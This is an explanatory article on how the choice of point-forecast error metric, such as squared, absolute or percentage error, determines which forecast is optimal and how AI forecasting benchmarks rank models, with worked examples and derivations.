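# How the choice of point-forecast error metric changes what AI evaluations reward

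## What a point forecast is and how its error is measured

A point forecast is a single number predicting an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's highest temperature or next month's sales of a shampoo. Forecasters usually think some outcomes are more likely than others, but a point forecast reduces those beliefs to one number. Once the outcome is known, an error metric, which statisticians call a scoring function, assigns a penalty based on the gap between the forecast and the outcome. The average penalty over many cases is a score, and people use such scores to rank weather services, sales planners and, increasingly, AI models.

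The best point forecast depends on which of several common error metrics is used. Squared error favours the mean of the possible outcomes, absolute error the median, and percentage error a value below the median, because the metrics differ in how they weigh misses above and below the forecast. Choosing a metric therefore also determines which forecast counts as best, though evaluations often don't mention this. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) wrote that requesting some point forecast and then scoring it with some metric "is not a meaningful endeavor".

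### From a distribution to one number

A sensible forecaster gives each face of a fair six-sided die a probability of one sixth. Those probabilities, taken over all the possible outcomes, are her predictive distribution. To turn the distribution into a single number, she needs a rule, which statisticians call a functional. One functional is the mean, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability, which is 3.5 for the die. Another is the median, a value with at least half of the probability at or below it and at least half at or above it. For the die, any number from 3 to 4 is a median. Quantiles extend the median to other shares of the probability. The 0.9 quantile is the smallest value that has at least 90% of the probability at or below it. For the die it is 6, because the faces up to 5 cover only about 83%.

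The die is an easy case because its distribution is symmetric, so 3.5 is both the mean and a median. Most quantities that people pay to have forecast have lopsided distributions. Sales cannot go below zero but can go very high during a promotion, and a few huge days pull the mean well above the median. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* centers on the point that different metrics pick out different one-number summaries of the same distribution, and that symmetry lets the squared-error and absolute-error answers coincide.

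A machine-learning model's training loss usually determines which functional its point forecasts represent. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach et al., 2025) notes that a point forecast is typically the mean if the model was trained on squared error and the median if it was trained on absolute error. A comparison on one error metric can therefore be unfair to models trained on another. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes machine-learning papers that compare methods on absolute error when only the proposed method was trained on it and every competitor was trained on squared error.

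### The metrics

Write $x_i$ for the forecast in case $i$, $y_i$ for the outcome and $n$ for the number of cases. The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared misses, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) takes the square root to get back to the units of the data:

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

People use squared-error metrics when large misses matter out of proportion to their size, since one miss of 10 adds as much to the total squared error as a hundred misses of 1. These metrics are especially common in meteorology. Gneiting found squared error in 58 of the 63 forecasting papers in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*.

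The mean absolute error (MAE) charges the same price for every unit of error:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|x_i-y_i|.$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) is appealing because it is easy to interpret and a single extreme outcome cannot swamp it. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months and the forecast is always 11, so MAE and mean squared error (MSE) both equal 1. If demand in one month changes from 10 to 20, MAE rises to 1.8 and MSE rises to 9.

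Neither number means much across different products. An MAE of 15 is excellent for something that sells 2,000 a month and dreadful for something that sells 30. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) deals with this by dividing each miss by the actual outcome:

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|x_i-y_i|}{|y_i|}.$$

Managers like the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) because a percentage needs no explaining. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting collected, between 44% and 52% of respondents used it. But MAPE is undefined when the outcome is zero, and it gives small outcomes a very large weight, which pushes the best forecast down. For a roll of a fair die, forecasting the mean of 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while forecasting 2 gives 52%.

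Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed a different way to remove the units. They divide the MAE by the average error that a very crude method, the naive forecast, would have made on the past data. The naive forecast just repeats the last observed value. It is an example of a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast that a model must beat before anybody takes it seriously. With past values $h_1,\dots,h_T$, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) and its squared-error counterpart, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), are

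$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}|h_t-h_{t-1}|},\qquad \text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{MSE}}{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(h_t-h_{t-1})^2}}.$$

MASE lets people compare errors across series of very different size, and it works when a series contains zeros. Hyndman and Koehler tested many measures on three real series, including monthly lubricant sales, and only MASE was never infinite or undefined. RMSSE has the same advantages but, like squared error, rewards forecasting the mean. For data with a weekly or yearly pattern, the denominator often uses the seasonal naive forecast instead, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

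A method with a MASE above 1 is often no worse than the naive forecast at the same horizon, because the numerator may include errors from forecasts made many months ahead, while the denominator includes only the naive forecast's one-step-ahead errors. *Error measures* cites competitive methods that scored 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

All of these metrics score one number. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes in the whole predictive distribution. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that the forecaster gives to outcomes at or below $z$. Then

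$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{z\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where the second term is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome $y$. The score is the total squared gap between the forecaster's curve and that step. Suppose the die lands on 6. The curve for a fair die stands at 1/6 between 1 and 2, at 2/6 between 2 and 3, and so on up to 5/6, while the step is still at 0. The squared gaps add up to 55/36, or about 1.53. A forecaster who had only said 3.5 would score 2.5, which is simply her absolute error. Over all six faces the full distribution averages 0.97 and the lone 3.5 averages 1.5.

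People use CRPS because it rewards honest estimates of uncertainty and still works for a model that gives a single number. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for time-series models, relies on this to put probabilistic and single-number models on one leaderboard. Evaluators usually approximate the CRPS integral from a few quantiles using the pinball loss, an absolute error that weights misses above and below the forecast differently. CRPS is roughly twice the average pinball loss, but *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) points out that some studies of electricity prices leave out the factor of two and publish "CRPS" values half the true size.

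### Where AI evaluations use them

The busiest area is probably time-series foundation models, large networks that developers train once on many series and then apply to new ones without refitting. In *$t_0$*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) call GIFT-Eval the standard benchmark for these models. It has 97 forecasting tasks and reports MASE and CRPS, each divided by the seasonal naive forecast's score on the same task, so a score of 1 here means a tie with that baseline. Google's TimesFM-3.0 led their comparison in September 2026 with a MASE of 0.667 and a CRPS of 0.456. Meyer and colleagues compute MASE on each model's median, while *LiveHouse-TS* computes MSE on the mean of each model's predictive distribution. Both match the point forecast to the metric, but the leaderboard alone doesn't show that this choice was made.

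Weather forecasting uses both point-forecast metrics and CRPS. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI, hybrid and physics-based weather models, starts from RMSE, average bias and a correlation measure because these underpin the international exchange of verification results. It treats good scores on them as necessary but not sufficient for an AI model. Newer systems issue an ensemble, a set of alternative forecasts that together represent a distribution. CRPS is suited to scoring these ensembles. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained Google's latest weather model to minimise CRPS directly, with 64 forecasts in each ensemble. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports CRPS for the ensemble and RMSE for its average.

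Biologists use the same metrics to score models that predict how the activity of thousands of genes changes after an experimenter turns one gene down. The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation, made MAE one of three metrics in its 2025 contest for such models. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that almost every entry did worse than the baseline on MAE. The 2026 contest uses six metrics, according to the institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) uses RMSE because a correlation can be very high when a model gets the direction of a change right but its size badly wrong. The paper's baseline predicts the same average response for every gene.

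Language models now forecast too, and evaluators often use two scores to assess them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) had models forecast simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game. It scored yes-or-no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome coded as 0 or 1. For numerical questions, such as how many cities a civilization will have at turn 240, it asked for five quantiles and computed CRPS. The two scores ranked the models differently. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026), three language models beat three time-series foundation models on CRPS in tasks where useful text came with the numbers.

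### Three forecasters and one distribution

Suppose a shop will sell 10, 20 or 60 units of a product tomorrow, each with a probability of one third. Three forecasters know these probabilities, but each has to give a single number. One says 10, one says 20 and one says 30.

The expected scores take a minute to work out. For the forecaster who says 20, the three possible misses are 10, 0 and 40. Their average is 16.7, the average of their squares is 567, and as percentages of the outcomes they are 100%, 0% and 67%, which average 56%. The same sums for the others give this, with the lowest score in each column in bold:

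| Forecast | MAPE | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **44%** | 20 | 867 |
| 20 | 56% | **16.7** | 567 |
| 30 | 100% | 20 | **467** |

Each forecaster wins exactly one metric, although all three have the same information. If these were three AI models, each developer could truthfully say that theirs had come first. The forecaster who says 30 has the best MSE but a MAPE more than twice the winner's. Switching to RMSE, MASE or RMSSE would not produce an overall winner, because on a single series RMSE and RMSSE rank the forecasts the same way as MSE, and MASE ranks them the same way as MAE. CRPS gives a single number the same score as MAE, so the forecast of 20 wins again, but a fourth forecaster who reported all three outcomes with their probabilities would score 11.1 and beat the other three.

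The same thing happens with far more than three outcomes. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value with three forecasters. A statistician, who knew the process that generated the data, forecast the true mean for each day. An optimist always forecast 5 and a pessimist always forecast 0.05, both ignoring the data. The statistician beat the pessimist on MSE, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist won on MAE, 0.96 to 0.97, and had a percentage error about eighteen times lower. The optimist beat both on a fourth metric, which divides the error by the forecast instead of the outcome. The statistician lost on MAE because the mean is the wrong forecast to report for that metric. When Gneiting added a forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median for absolute error, that forecaster got an MAE of 0.86.

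Language models show the same reversal. *Is Capability a Liability* (2026) reports that, on the same set of numerical forecasts, more capable models score better than less capable ones under the Brier score but worse under CRPS, so readers need to know what a metric rewards before they trust its ranking.

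## Working out which forecast each metric rewards

One short calculation settles the matter for nearly every metric in use. A forecaster has a predictive distribution for an outcome $Y$, with density $f(y)$, and must report a single number $x$. If a metric $S(x,y)$ will score her, the score she should expect is

$$\mathbb{E}[S(x,Y)]=\int S(x,y)\,f(y)\,dy.$$

For the usual metrics, a plot of this expected score against every $x$ she could report is shaped like a valley, with the optimal forecast at the bottom, where the slope is zero. She can find it by taking the derivative with respect to $x$, setting it to zero and solving. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) uses this method to get a single quantity from a full distribution of future demand. For discrete outcomes such as die rolls or unit sales, a sum replaces the integral and little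 else changes.

The calculation takes the forecaster's probabilities as given. If they are inaccurate, she can report the summary of them that the metric rewards and still score badly.

### MSE and the mean

Squared error is the easiest case, because the square expands:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]=x^2-2x\,\mathbb{E}[Y]+\mathbb{E}[Y^2].$$

The derivative is $2x-2\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, which is zero when $x=\mathbb{E}[Y]$. The second derivative is 2, so this is a minimum, and the optimal forecast under MSE is the mean.

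Rearranging the same expression, with $\mu$ for the mean, shows what any other answer costs:

$$\mathbb{E}[(x-Y)^2]=\text{Var}(Y)+(x-\mu)^2.$$

Expected squared error is the variance plus the squared distance between the forecast and the mean. No point forecast can reduce the variance. In the shop that sells 10, 20 or 60 units, the variance is 467 and the mean is 30, so forecasting 20 adds 100, which gives the 567 in the earlier table.

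The slope also explains why rare, large outcomes matter so much under squared error. Each possible outcome pulls the forecast towards itself in proportion to its distance, and the pulls cancel at the mean. One outcome a hundred units away pulls as hard as a hundred equally likely outcomes one unit away.

### MAE and the median

For absolute error, split the expected score into outcomes below the forecast and outcomes above it:

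$$\mathbb{E}|x-Y|=\int_{-\infty}^{x}(x-y)f(y)\,dy+\int_{x}^{\infty}(y-x)f(y)\,dy.$$

Now raise the forecast by a tiny amount. Every miss on an outcome below $x$ grows by that amount, and every miss on an outcome above $x$ shrinks by the same amount. The slope is therefore the probability below minus the probability above. With $F(x)$ for the probability of an outcome at or below $x$,

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}|x-Y|=F(x)-\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)=2F(x)-1,$$

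and this is zero when $F(x)=\tfrac12$. The optimal forecast under MAE is the median.

The slope depends only on the probability on each side of the forecast, not on how far away the outcomes are, so raising the shop's best day from 60 units to 6,000 would leave the optimal forecast at 20.

The same argument covers the pinball loss, which penalizes each unit of under-forecast by $\alpha$ and each unit of over-forecast by $1-\alpha$. The slope of the expected loss becomes $(1-\alpha)F(x)-\alpha(1-F(x)) = F(x)-\alpha$, so the optimal forecast is the $\alpha$ quantile. If running one unit short costs four times as much as having one left over, then $\alpha=0.8$ and the forecaster should report the number she expects demand to stay under 80% of the time.

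### MAPE and the median of a reweighted distribution

Percentage error looks harder, since the outcome now appears in the denominator. But the division can move over to the density. For outcomes that are always positive,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|x-Y|}{Y}\right]=\int_0^\infty |x-y|\;\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy.$$

This is the absolute-error problem again, with $f(y)/y$ where $f(y)$ used to be. The new function does not integrate to 1, so divide it by its total, $k=\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$, to get a proper density $g(y)=f(y)/(ky)$. The expected MAPE is then $k$ times the expected absolute error under $g$. Since $k$ does not depend on $x$, the previous derivation applies unchanged and the best forecast is the median of $g$. It is the $x$ that solves

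$$\int_0^{x}\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy=\int_x^{\infty}\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy.$$

Gneiting calls this number the (-1)-median, after the power of $y$ in the weight. He also proves a general theorem for any metric multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ that depends only on the outcome. The optimal forecast is the same functional as for the unweighted metric, but computed from the distribution reweighted by $w(y)$.

For the die, faces 1 to 6 get weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, which add up to 2.45. Half of that is 1.225. Face 1 has a weight of 1.00, and faces 1 and 2 together have 1.50, so the halfway point falls on 2, the forecast that scored 52% in the earlier example.

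The same method works for a model that produces simulated outcomes instead of a formula, as West (2020) notes in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*. Each simulated outcome $y$ gets a weight of $1/y$, and the forecast is the outcome at which the weights, added from the smallest outcome up, reach half their total. The same weights can be used in training. De Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016) showed in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* that finding the best model under MAPE is the same as fitting a model to absolute error with those weights.

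For any continuous distribution of positive outcomes, the MAPE optimum is strictly below the ordinary median $m$. The optimum is the median after each outcome $y$ is weighted by $1/y$. Outcomes below $m$ get weights larger than $1/m$ and outcomes above it get smaller ones, so more than half of the reweighted probability lies below $m$ and the new median must be lower. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) warns that it is sometimes much lower.

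A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. Suppose a shop will sell either 10 or 100 units. Saying 10 when it sells 100 is a 90% error, and saying 100 when it sells 10 is a 900% error. A forecaster who is 90% sure of selling 100 expects a MAPE of 90% if she says 100 and 81% if she says 10. She therefore does better by saying 10, even though she thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance. Saying 100 gives a lower expected MAPE only when its probability is above 10/11.

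The choice of metric affects which models win as well as what people report. In *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, Tofallis found that using MAPE to choose among prediction methods systematically selects those that predict too low. He proposes scoring the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to outcome instead.

If an outcome is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, the forecast that minimises expected MAPE is zero. With a forecast of 0.5, an outcome of 0.01 produces an error of 4,900%, and an outcome of 0.001 produces 49,900%. Outcomes ten times smaller are ten times rarer, but their errors are about ten times larger, so each tenfold step towards zero adds about the same amount to the expected score. There are infinitely many such steps, so the expected MAPE is infinite. The same is true for every positive forecast, while a forecast of zero scores exactly 100%.

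De Myttenaere and colleagues proved when expected MAPE has an ordinary optimum. Roughly, the probability of an outcome smaller than $\varepsilon$ has to shrink faster than $\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. If it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, every forecast except zero has an infinite expected MAPE. If it shrinks like $\varepsilon^2$, the expected scores are finite and an ordinary optimum exists.

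Common models fail that condition. West points to log-T distributions, which resemble the lognormal but have heavier tails and often arise when people model the logarithm of sales. For these distributions, the weights $f(y)/y$ add up to infinity, so the (-1)-median does not exist. Forecasters can restrict the distribution to a finite range, but the (-1)-median then depends on the cutoff they choose. On a real test set every score is finite, but a few near-zero outcomes can account for most of the average.

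### A lognormal example

A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Lognormal quantities are always positive and have a long right tail, so they are a fair stand-in for sales, prices or claim sizes. Let $m$ be the mean of the logarithm and $v$ its variance. West gives the three optima in closed form:

$$\text{mean}=e^{m+v/2},\qquad \text{median}=e^{m},\qquad (-1)\text{-median}=e^{m-v}.$$

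The last of these is also the mode, the most likely value. It has a simple form because dividing the lognormal density by $y$ and rescaling gives another lognormal with the same $v$ and a log-mean of $m-v$.

With $m=0$ and $v=1$, the mean is 1.65, the median is 1.00 and the MAPE optimum is 0.37. Gneiting uses "relative error" for the metric that divides by the forecast instead of the outcome. This error is at most 100% when the forecast is too high and unbounded when it is too low, the reverse of MAPE. The optimal forecast under relative error is the median of the distribution reweighted by $y$, which here is $e^{m+v}=2.72$.

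The expected scores of these four forecasts, with the lowest in each column in bold, are:

| Forecast | MSE | MAE | MAPE | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 6.31 | 1.32 | **68%** | 360% |
| 1.00 | 5.09 | **1.13** | 113% | 113% |
| 1.65 | **4.67** | 1.26 | 197% | 77% |
| 2.72 | 5.81 | 1.86 | 360% | **68%** |

All four forecasters know the true distribution exactly, but the highest forecast is more than seven times the lowest, and reporting the mean gives nearly three times the lowest achievable MAPE. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) shows the same effect in a simulated lognormal series, where the three usual optimal forecasts are about 4.5, 2.5 and 1.

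The gap between the mean and the MAPE optimum grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. For a log-variance of $v$, the mean is $e^{1.5v}$ times the MAPE optimum, or about 4.5 times when $v=1$. West's example has two products with medians of 7 and 14 and log-variances of 0.04 and 0.09. Their means are 7.14 and 14.64 and their (-1)-medians are 6.73 and 12.80, which are gaps of 6% and 14%. The choice of metric may therefore matter much more for next year's forecast than for next week's.

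### The other common metrics

Most of the remaining metrics are variations on these, and the same calculation finds their optimal forecasts. The last column gives the optimal forecast for the lognormal case with $m=0$ and $v=1$.

| Metric | Optimal forecast | Condition or remark | Lognormal case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSE, RMSE | Mean | Root taken after averaging over many cases | 1.65 |
| RMSSE | Mean | As for RMSE; scale comes from past data | 1.65 |
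| R-squared | Mean | Higher is better | 1.65 |
| MAE | Median | | 1.00 |
| MASE | Median | Scale comes from past data | 1.00 |
| WAPE | Median | Many outcomes in the denominator | 1.00 |
| Pinball loss at $\alpha$ | $\alpha$ quantile | 0.9 quantile shown | 3.60 |
| Huber loss | Usually between median and mean | Depends on the threshold; 1 shown | 1.15 |
| RMSLE | Back-transformed mean of the logs | $\log(1+y)$ version shown | 1.24 |
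| MAPE | (-1)-median | Positive outcomes, finite $\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$ | 0.37 |
| Relative error | Median reweighted by $y$ | Positive outcomes | 2.72 |
| sMAPE | No simple functional | Median in this case only by luck | 1.00 |

**Scaled metrics.** Dividing a metric by a positive constant doesn't change which forecast minimizes it. The scales in MASE and RMSSE are fixed before the forecast is made, so MASE has the same optimal forecast as MAE, and RMSSE has the same one as MSE. Likewise, the forecast that minimizes MSE maximizes R-squared, which is 1 minus the model's squared error divided by the squared error of a reference forecast, usually the plain average of the outcomes. Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer (2022), in *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment*, treat R-squared as one example of a skill score, a measure of improvement over a reference. Skill scores can be built from other metrics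 in the same way.

WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error, divides the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all outcomes. Every competitor on a given test set has the same denominator, so WAPE ranks them exactly as MAE does. But the forecaster doesn't know the outcomes in that denominator when she chooses her forecasts. If the test set is large, their total is close to predictable and she should report medians. With a single outcome in the denominator, WAPE equals MAPE, and the optimal forecast drops to the (-1)-median. Computing WAPE separately for each product over a few days and then averaging the results therefore rewards a forecast somewhere between the median and the (-1)-median.

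What RMSE rewards also depends on when the evaluator takes the square root. Taking it after averaging over all cases does not change the ranking from MSE. But if the evaluator takes it for each series first, and each series has only one outcome, the root of the squared error is the absolute error, so the evaluation rewards forecasting the median instead of the mean.

**Logarithmic error.** The root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) applies squared error to $\log(1+x)$ and $\log(1+y)$. On the log scale the optimal forecast is the mean, so on the original scale it is

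$$x=e^{\mathbb{E}[\log(1+Y)]}-1.$$

This optimum is never above the ordinary mean. If zeros are impossible, people often leave out the 1, and the optimum becomes the geometric mean $e^{\mathbb{E}[\log Y]}$, which for a lognormal is the median. Tofallis recommends the log ratio, and squaring it rewards the same forecast. His measure removes MAPE's extreme low bias, but a planner who needs the mean, 1.65 in the example, would still get 1.00.

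**Huber loss** squares errors up to a threshold $a$ and grows linearly beyond it. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, calls its optimal forecast the Huber mean. An outcome's influence on the Huber mean grows in proportion to its distance from the forecast, as with squared error, but stops growing once the distance reaches $a$. A very small $a$ gives the median and a very large one gives the mean. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology uses $a=3$ °C to score forecasts of daily maximum temperature.

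**Symmetric percentage error.** The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each miss by the average of the forecast and the outcome. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{sign}(x-Y)\,\frac{Y}{(x+Y)^2}\right]=0.$$

The sMAPE optimum resembles a reweighted median, except that the weight $Y/(x+Y)^2$ contains the forecast itself, so it generally has to be found numerically. The lognormal case is easy only because sMAPE depends solely on the ratio of forecast to outcome, and the log of the outcome is symmetric there. For a fair die the optimum is 4, above the mean of 3.5 and twice the MAPE optimum. The name "symmetric" is misleading because, for a given outcome, sMAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. For an outcome of 10, *Error measures* gives a penalty of 10.5% for a forecast of 9 and 9.5% for a forecast of 11.

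Some practitioners are still unsure which statistic minimises MAPE and sMAPE. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019), for example, says "we don't know". That is fair for sMAPE, at least if the answer has to be a named statistic, but Gneiting had published the answer for MAPE years earlier.

The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, but medians and (-1)-medians usually don't add up this way. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) gives the example of two independent products whose demand follows the same skewed gamma distribution. The best forecast for each product is 2 under MSE, 1.678 under MAE and 0.693 under MAPE. For total demand, the best forecast under MSE is 4, the sum of the two separate forecasts. Under MAE it is 3.672, slightly more than the sum of 3.356, and under MAPE it is 2.674, nearly twice the sum of 1.386.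 A company selling these products therefore can't have product forecasts that add up to the total and also get the lowest possible MAPE at both levels.

### When the optima coincide

MSE and MAE have the same optimal forecast when the distribution is symmetric, and Gneiting cites a broader result by the economist Clive Granger. If the density is symmetric and continuous with a single peak, the centre of the distribution is the optimal forecast under any metric that depends only on the absolute error and is lowest when that error is zero. This includes Huber loss as well as MSE and MAE.

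Symmetry does not make the MAPE optimum match the MSE and MAE optima, because MAPE depends on the outcome as well as the miss. A fair die roll is symmetric around 3.5, but its MAPE optimum is 2. The percentage metrics have the same optimal forecast as the others only when the uncertainty is small compared with the size of the outcome, or when one value is so probable that reweighting the outcomes does not change the optimum. For a product that sells 20 units with probability 90%, and 10 or 30 with probability 5% each, the optimal forecast is 20 under MSE, MAE and MAPE.

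### Consistent metrics and elicitable functionals

So far we have started with a metric and worked out the optimal forecast. Evaluators often need to do the reverse. For example, an evaluator who wants forecasters to report means has to find a metric under which the mean is the optimal forecast.

A metric $S$ is consistent for a functional $T$ if, for every distribution $F$ in some agreed class and every alternative forecast $x$,

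$$\mathbb{E}_F[S(T(F),Y)]\le \mathbb{E}_F[S(x,Y)].$$

A metric is strictly consistent for a functional if the correct values of the functional, and no others, achieve the best expected score. Consistency without strictness allows useless metrics, such as one that gives every forecast a score of zero, which is consistent for the mean, the median and any other functional. Fissler and colleagues compare strict consistency to a truth serum because forecasters do best by reporting the functional correctly.

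A functional is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent metric exists for it. The mean, the median and all other quantiles are elicitable under mild conditions. The (-1)-median is also elicitable, since absolute percentage error is strictly consistent for it whenever $\mathbb{E}[1/Y]$ is finite.

Some familiar summaries, such as the variance, are not elicitable. If a forecaster is certain that the outcome will be 0, or certain that it will be 10, the variance is zero, so a strictly consistent metric for the variance would have to make "zero" the best report in both cases. Now suppose a fair coin decides between 0 and 10. The expected score for any report is the average of its expected scores in the two certain cases, so "zero" would still be the best report, but the variance is now 25. No metric can therefore be strictly consistent for the variance. In general, a functional is elicitable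 only if, whenever two distributions share a value of it, any mixture of them shares that value too, a condition Gneiting credits to Kent Osband. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, is popular in finance but fails this test. Fissler and colleagues point out that asking for two numbers at once partly solves the problem. The mean and variance are elicitable as a pair, and so are expected shortfall and the matching quantile.

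**All the metrics for the mean.** Squared error is one of many metrics that reward the mean. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that, under smoothness conditions, a metric that is zero for a perfect forecast and never negative is consistent for the mean exactly when it has the form

$$S(x,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards or stays straight. Statisticians call these Bregman functions. To picture one, draw the curve $\phi$, then draw the straight line that touches it at the forecast $x$. The score is the height of the curve above that line at the outcome $y$.

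The line is what makes the mean come out. The average height of a straight line over all the outcomes depends only on the average outcome, so the details of the distribution cancel. What the forecaster loses by reporting $x$ instead of the mean $\mu$ is

$$\phi(\mu)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(\mu-x),$$

which is the same gap between curve and line, measured at $\mu$. It is never negative, and if $\phi$ is strictly convex it is zero only when $x=\mu$.

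Choosing $\phi(y)=y^2$ gives squared error. Choosing $\phi(y)=y\log y$ gives $y\log(y/x)-y+x$, which is half of the Poisson deviance that insurers use for claim counts. The usual scores for yes-or-no forecasts are also in this family, because the probability of an event is the mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1. Savage also showed that squared error is the only member of the family, up to a constant factor, that depends only on the difference between forecast and outcome. Every other member penalizes the same difference more at some levels of the outcome than at others, so two metrics that both reward forecasting the mean can still rank imperfect models differently.

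**All the metrics for a quantile.** The counterpart for quantiles, which Gneiting credits to Thomson (1979) and Saerens (2000), is the family

$$S(x,y)=\bigl(\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}-\alpha\bigr)\bigl(g(x)-g(y)\bigr),$$

where $g$ is any function that never decreases and the bracket with the indicator equals $1-\alpha$ if the forecast is at or above the outcome and $-\alpha$ if it is below. Taking $g(x)=x$ gives the pinball loss, and $\alpha=\tfrac12$ then gives half the absolute error. These are the generalised piecewise linear functions.

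The function $g$ stretches or squeezes the number line without changing the order of the outcomes, and a quantile depends only on that order. If half of all days have sales below 20, then half of all days have log-sales below $\log 20$. Absolute error on logarithms therefore still rewards the median. Squared error on logarithms does not reward the mean, because the mean depends on the distances between outcomes, which the logarithm changes.

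Squared error and absolute percentage error reward different functionals, so one set of forecasts usually can't minimise both. Gneiting gives the example of the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census with five measures, including RMSE and MAPE. He called it impossible to minimise both of these.

### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting's simulated asset makes all this concrete. Its value on day $t$ is $Y_t=Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean zero and a variance that changes from day to day:

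$$\sigma_t^2=0.20\,Z_{t-1}^2+0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2+0.05.$$

A large swing one day raises the next day's variance, so calm and turbulent periods alternate, much as they do in markets. The long-run average value is 1. The statistician forecasts the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$, while the optimist always forecasts 5 and the pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The fourth forecaster, whom Gneiting calls "Mr. Bayes", has the same information as the statistician and also knows in advance which metric will apply, so he reports the optimal forecast for it.

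These are all the average scores, with the two percentage-type errors as multiples (1.00 means 100%) and the lowest value in each column in bold:

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
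| Mr. Bayes | **5.07** | **0.86** | **1.00** | **0.75** |

The statistician narrowly loses to the pessimist on absolute error because the outcomes are skewed. The square of a normal variable falls below its mean about 68% of the time, so her forecast is too high on roughly two days out of three. The median is $0.455\,\sigma_t^2$, less than half her forecast. Mr. Bayes forecasts this median and gets the lowest absolute error. For relative error, he multiplies her forecast by 2.366 and scores 0.75, better than the optimist's 0.87.

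The percentage column differs from the others because squares of normal variables often land extremely close to zero. Their chance of falling below a tiny $\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly than $\varepsilon$, which violates the condition that de Myttenaere and colleagues later proved, so no positive forecast has a finite expected score. Smaller forecasts score better, and this is the only reason the pessimist does well here. Mr. Bayes, who knows as much about the asset as anyone can, reports 0.0000000001 every day and scores 1.00.

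## Choosing a metric that matches how the forecast will be used

The choice of metric should start with how the forecast will be used, because the use determines which point forecast is best. The evaluator writes down the decision that depends on the forecast and how bad an error would be in each direction. From that she works out which functional the decision needs, such as the mean or the 80% quantile. She then picks a metric that is consistent for that functional and tells the forecasters what it is before they start.

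### What to tell forecasters

Gneiting accepts two ways of asking for a point forecast. The evaluator can disclose the metric in advance, so that forecasters can report the number that minimises their expected score, or name a functional, such as the median, and score the answers with a metric consistent for it. Disclosing the metric works well for software, because developers can train a model on the metric or compute the optimal forecast from the model's output. A named functional is better for human forecasters, because it can be described in plain words, such as "a number that sales are equally likely to beat or miss" for the median. If a contest uses metrics that reward different functionals, Gneiting recommends letting entrants submit a separate forecast for each.

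Either approach makes a contest fair without making the forecasts useful. For example, Mr. Bayes's near-zero forecasts were optimal under absolute percentage error, but nobody could have used them.

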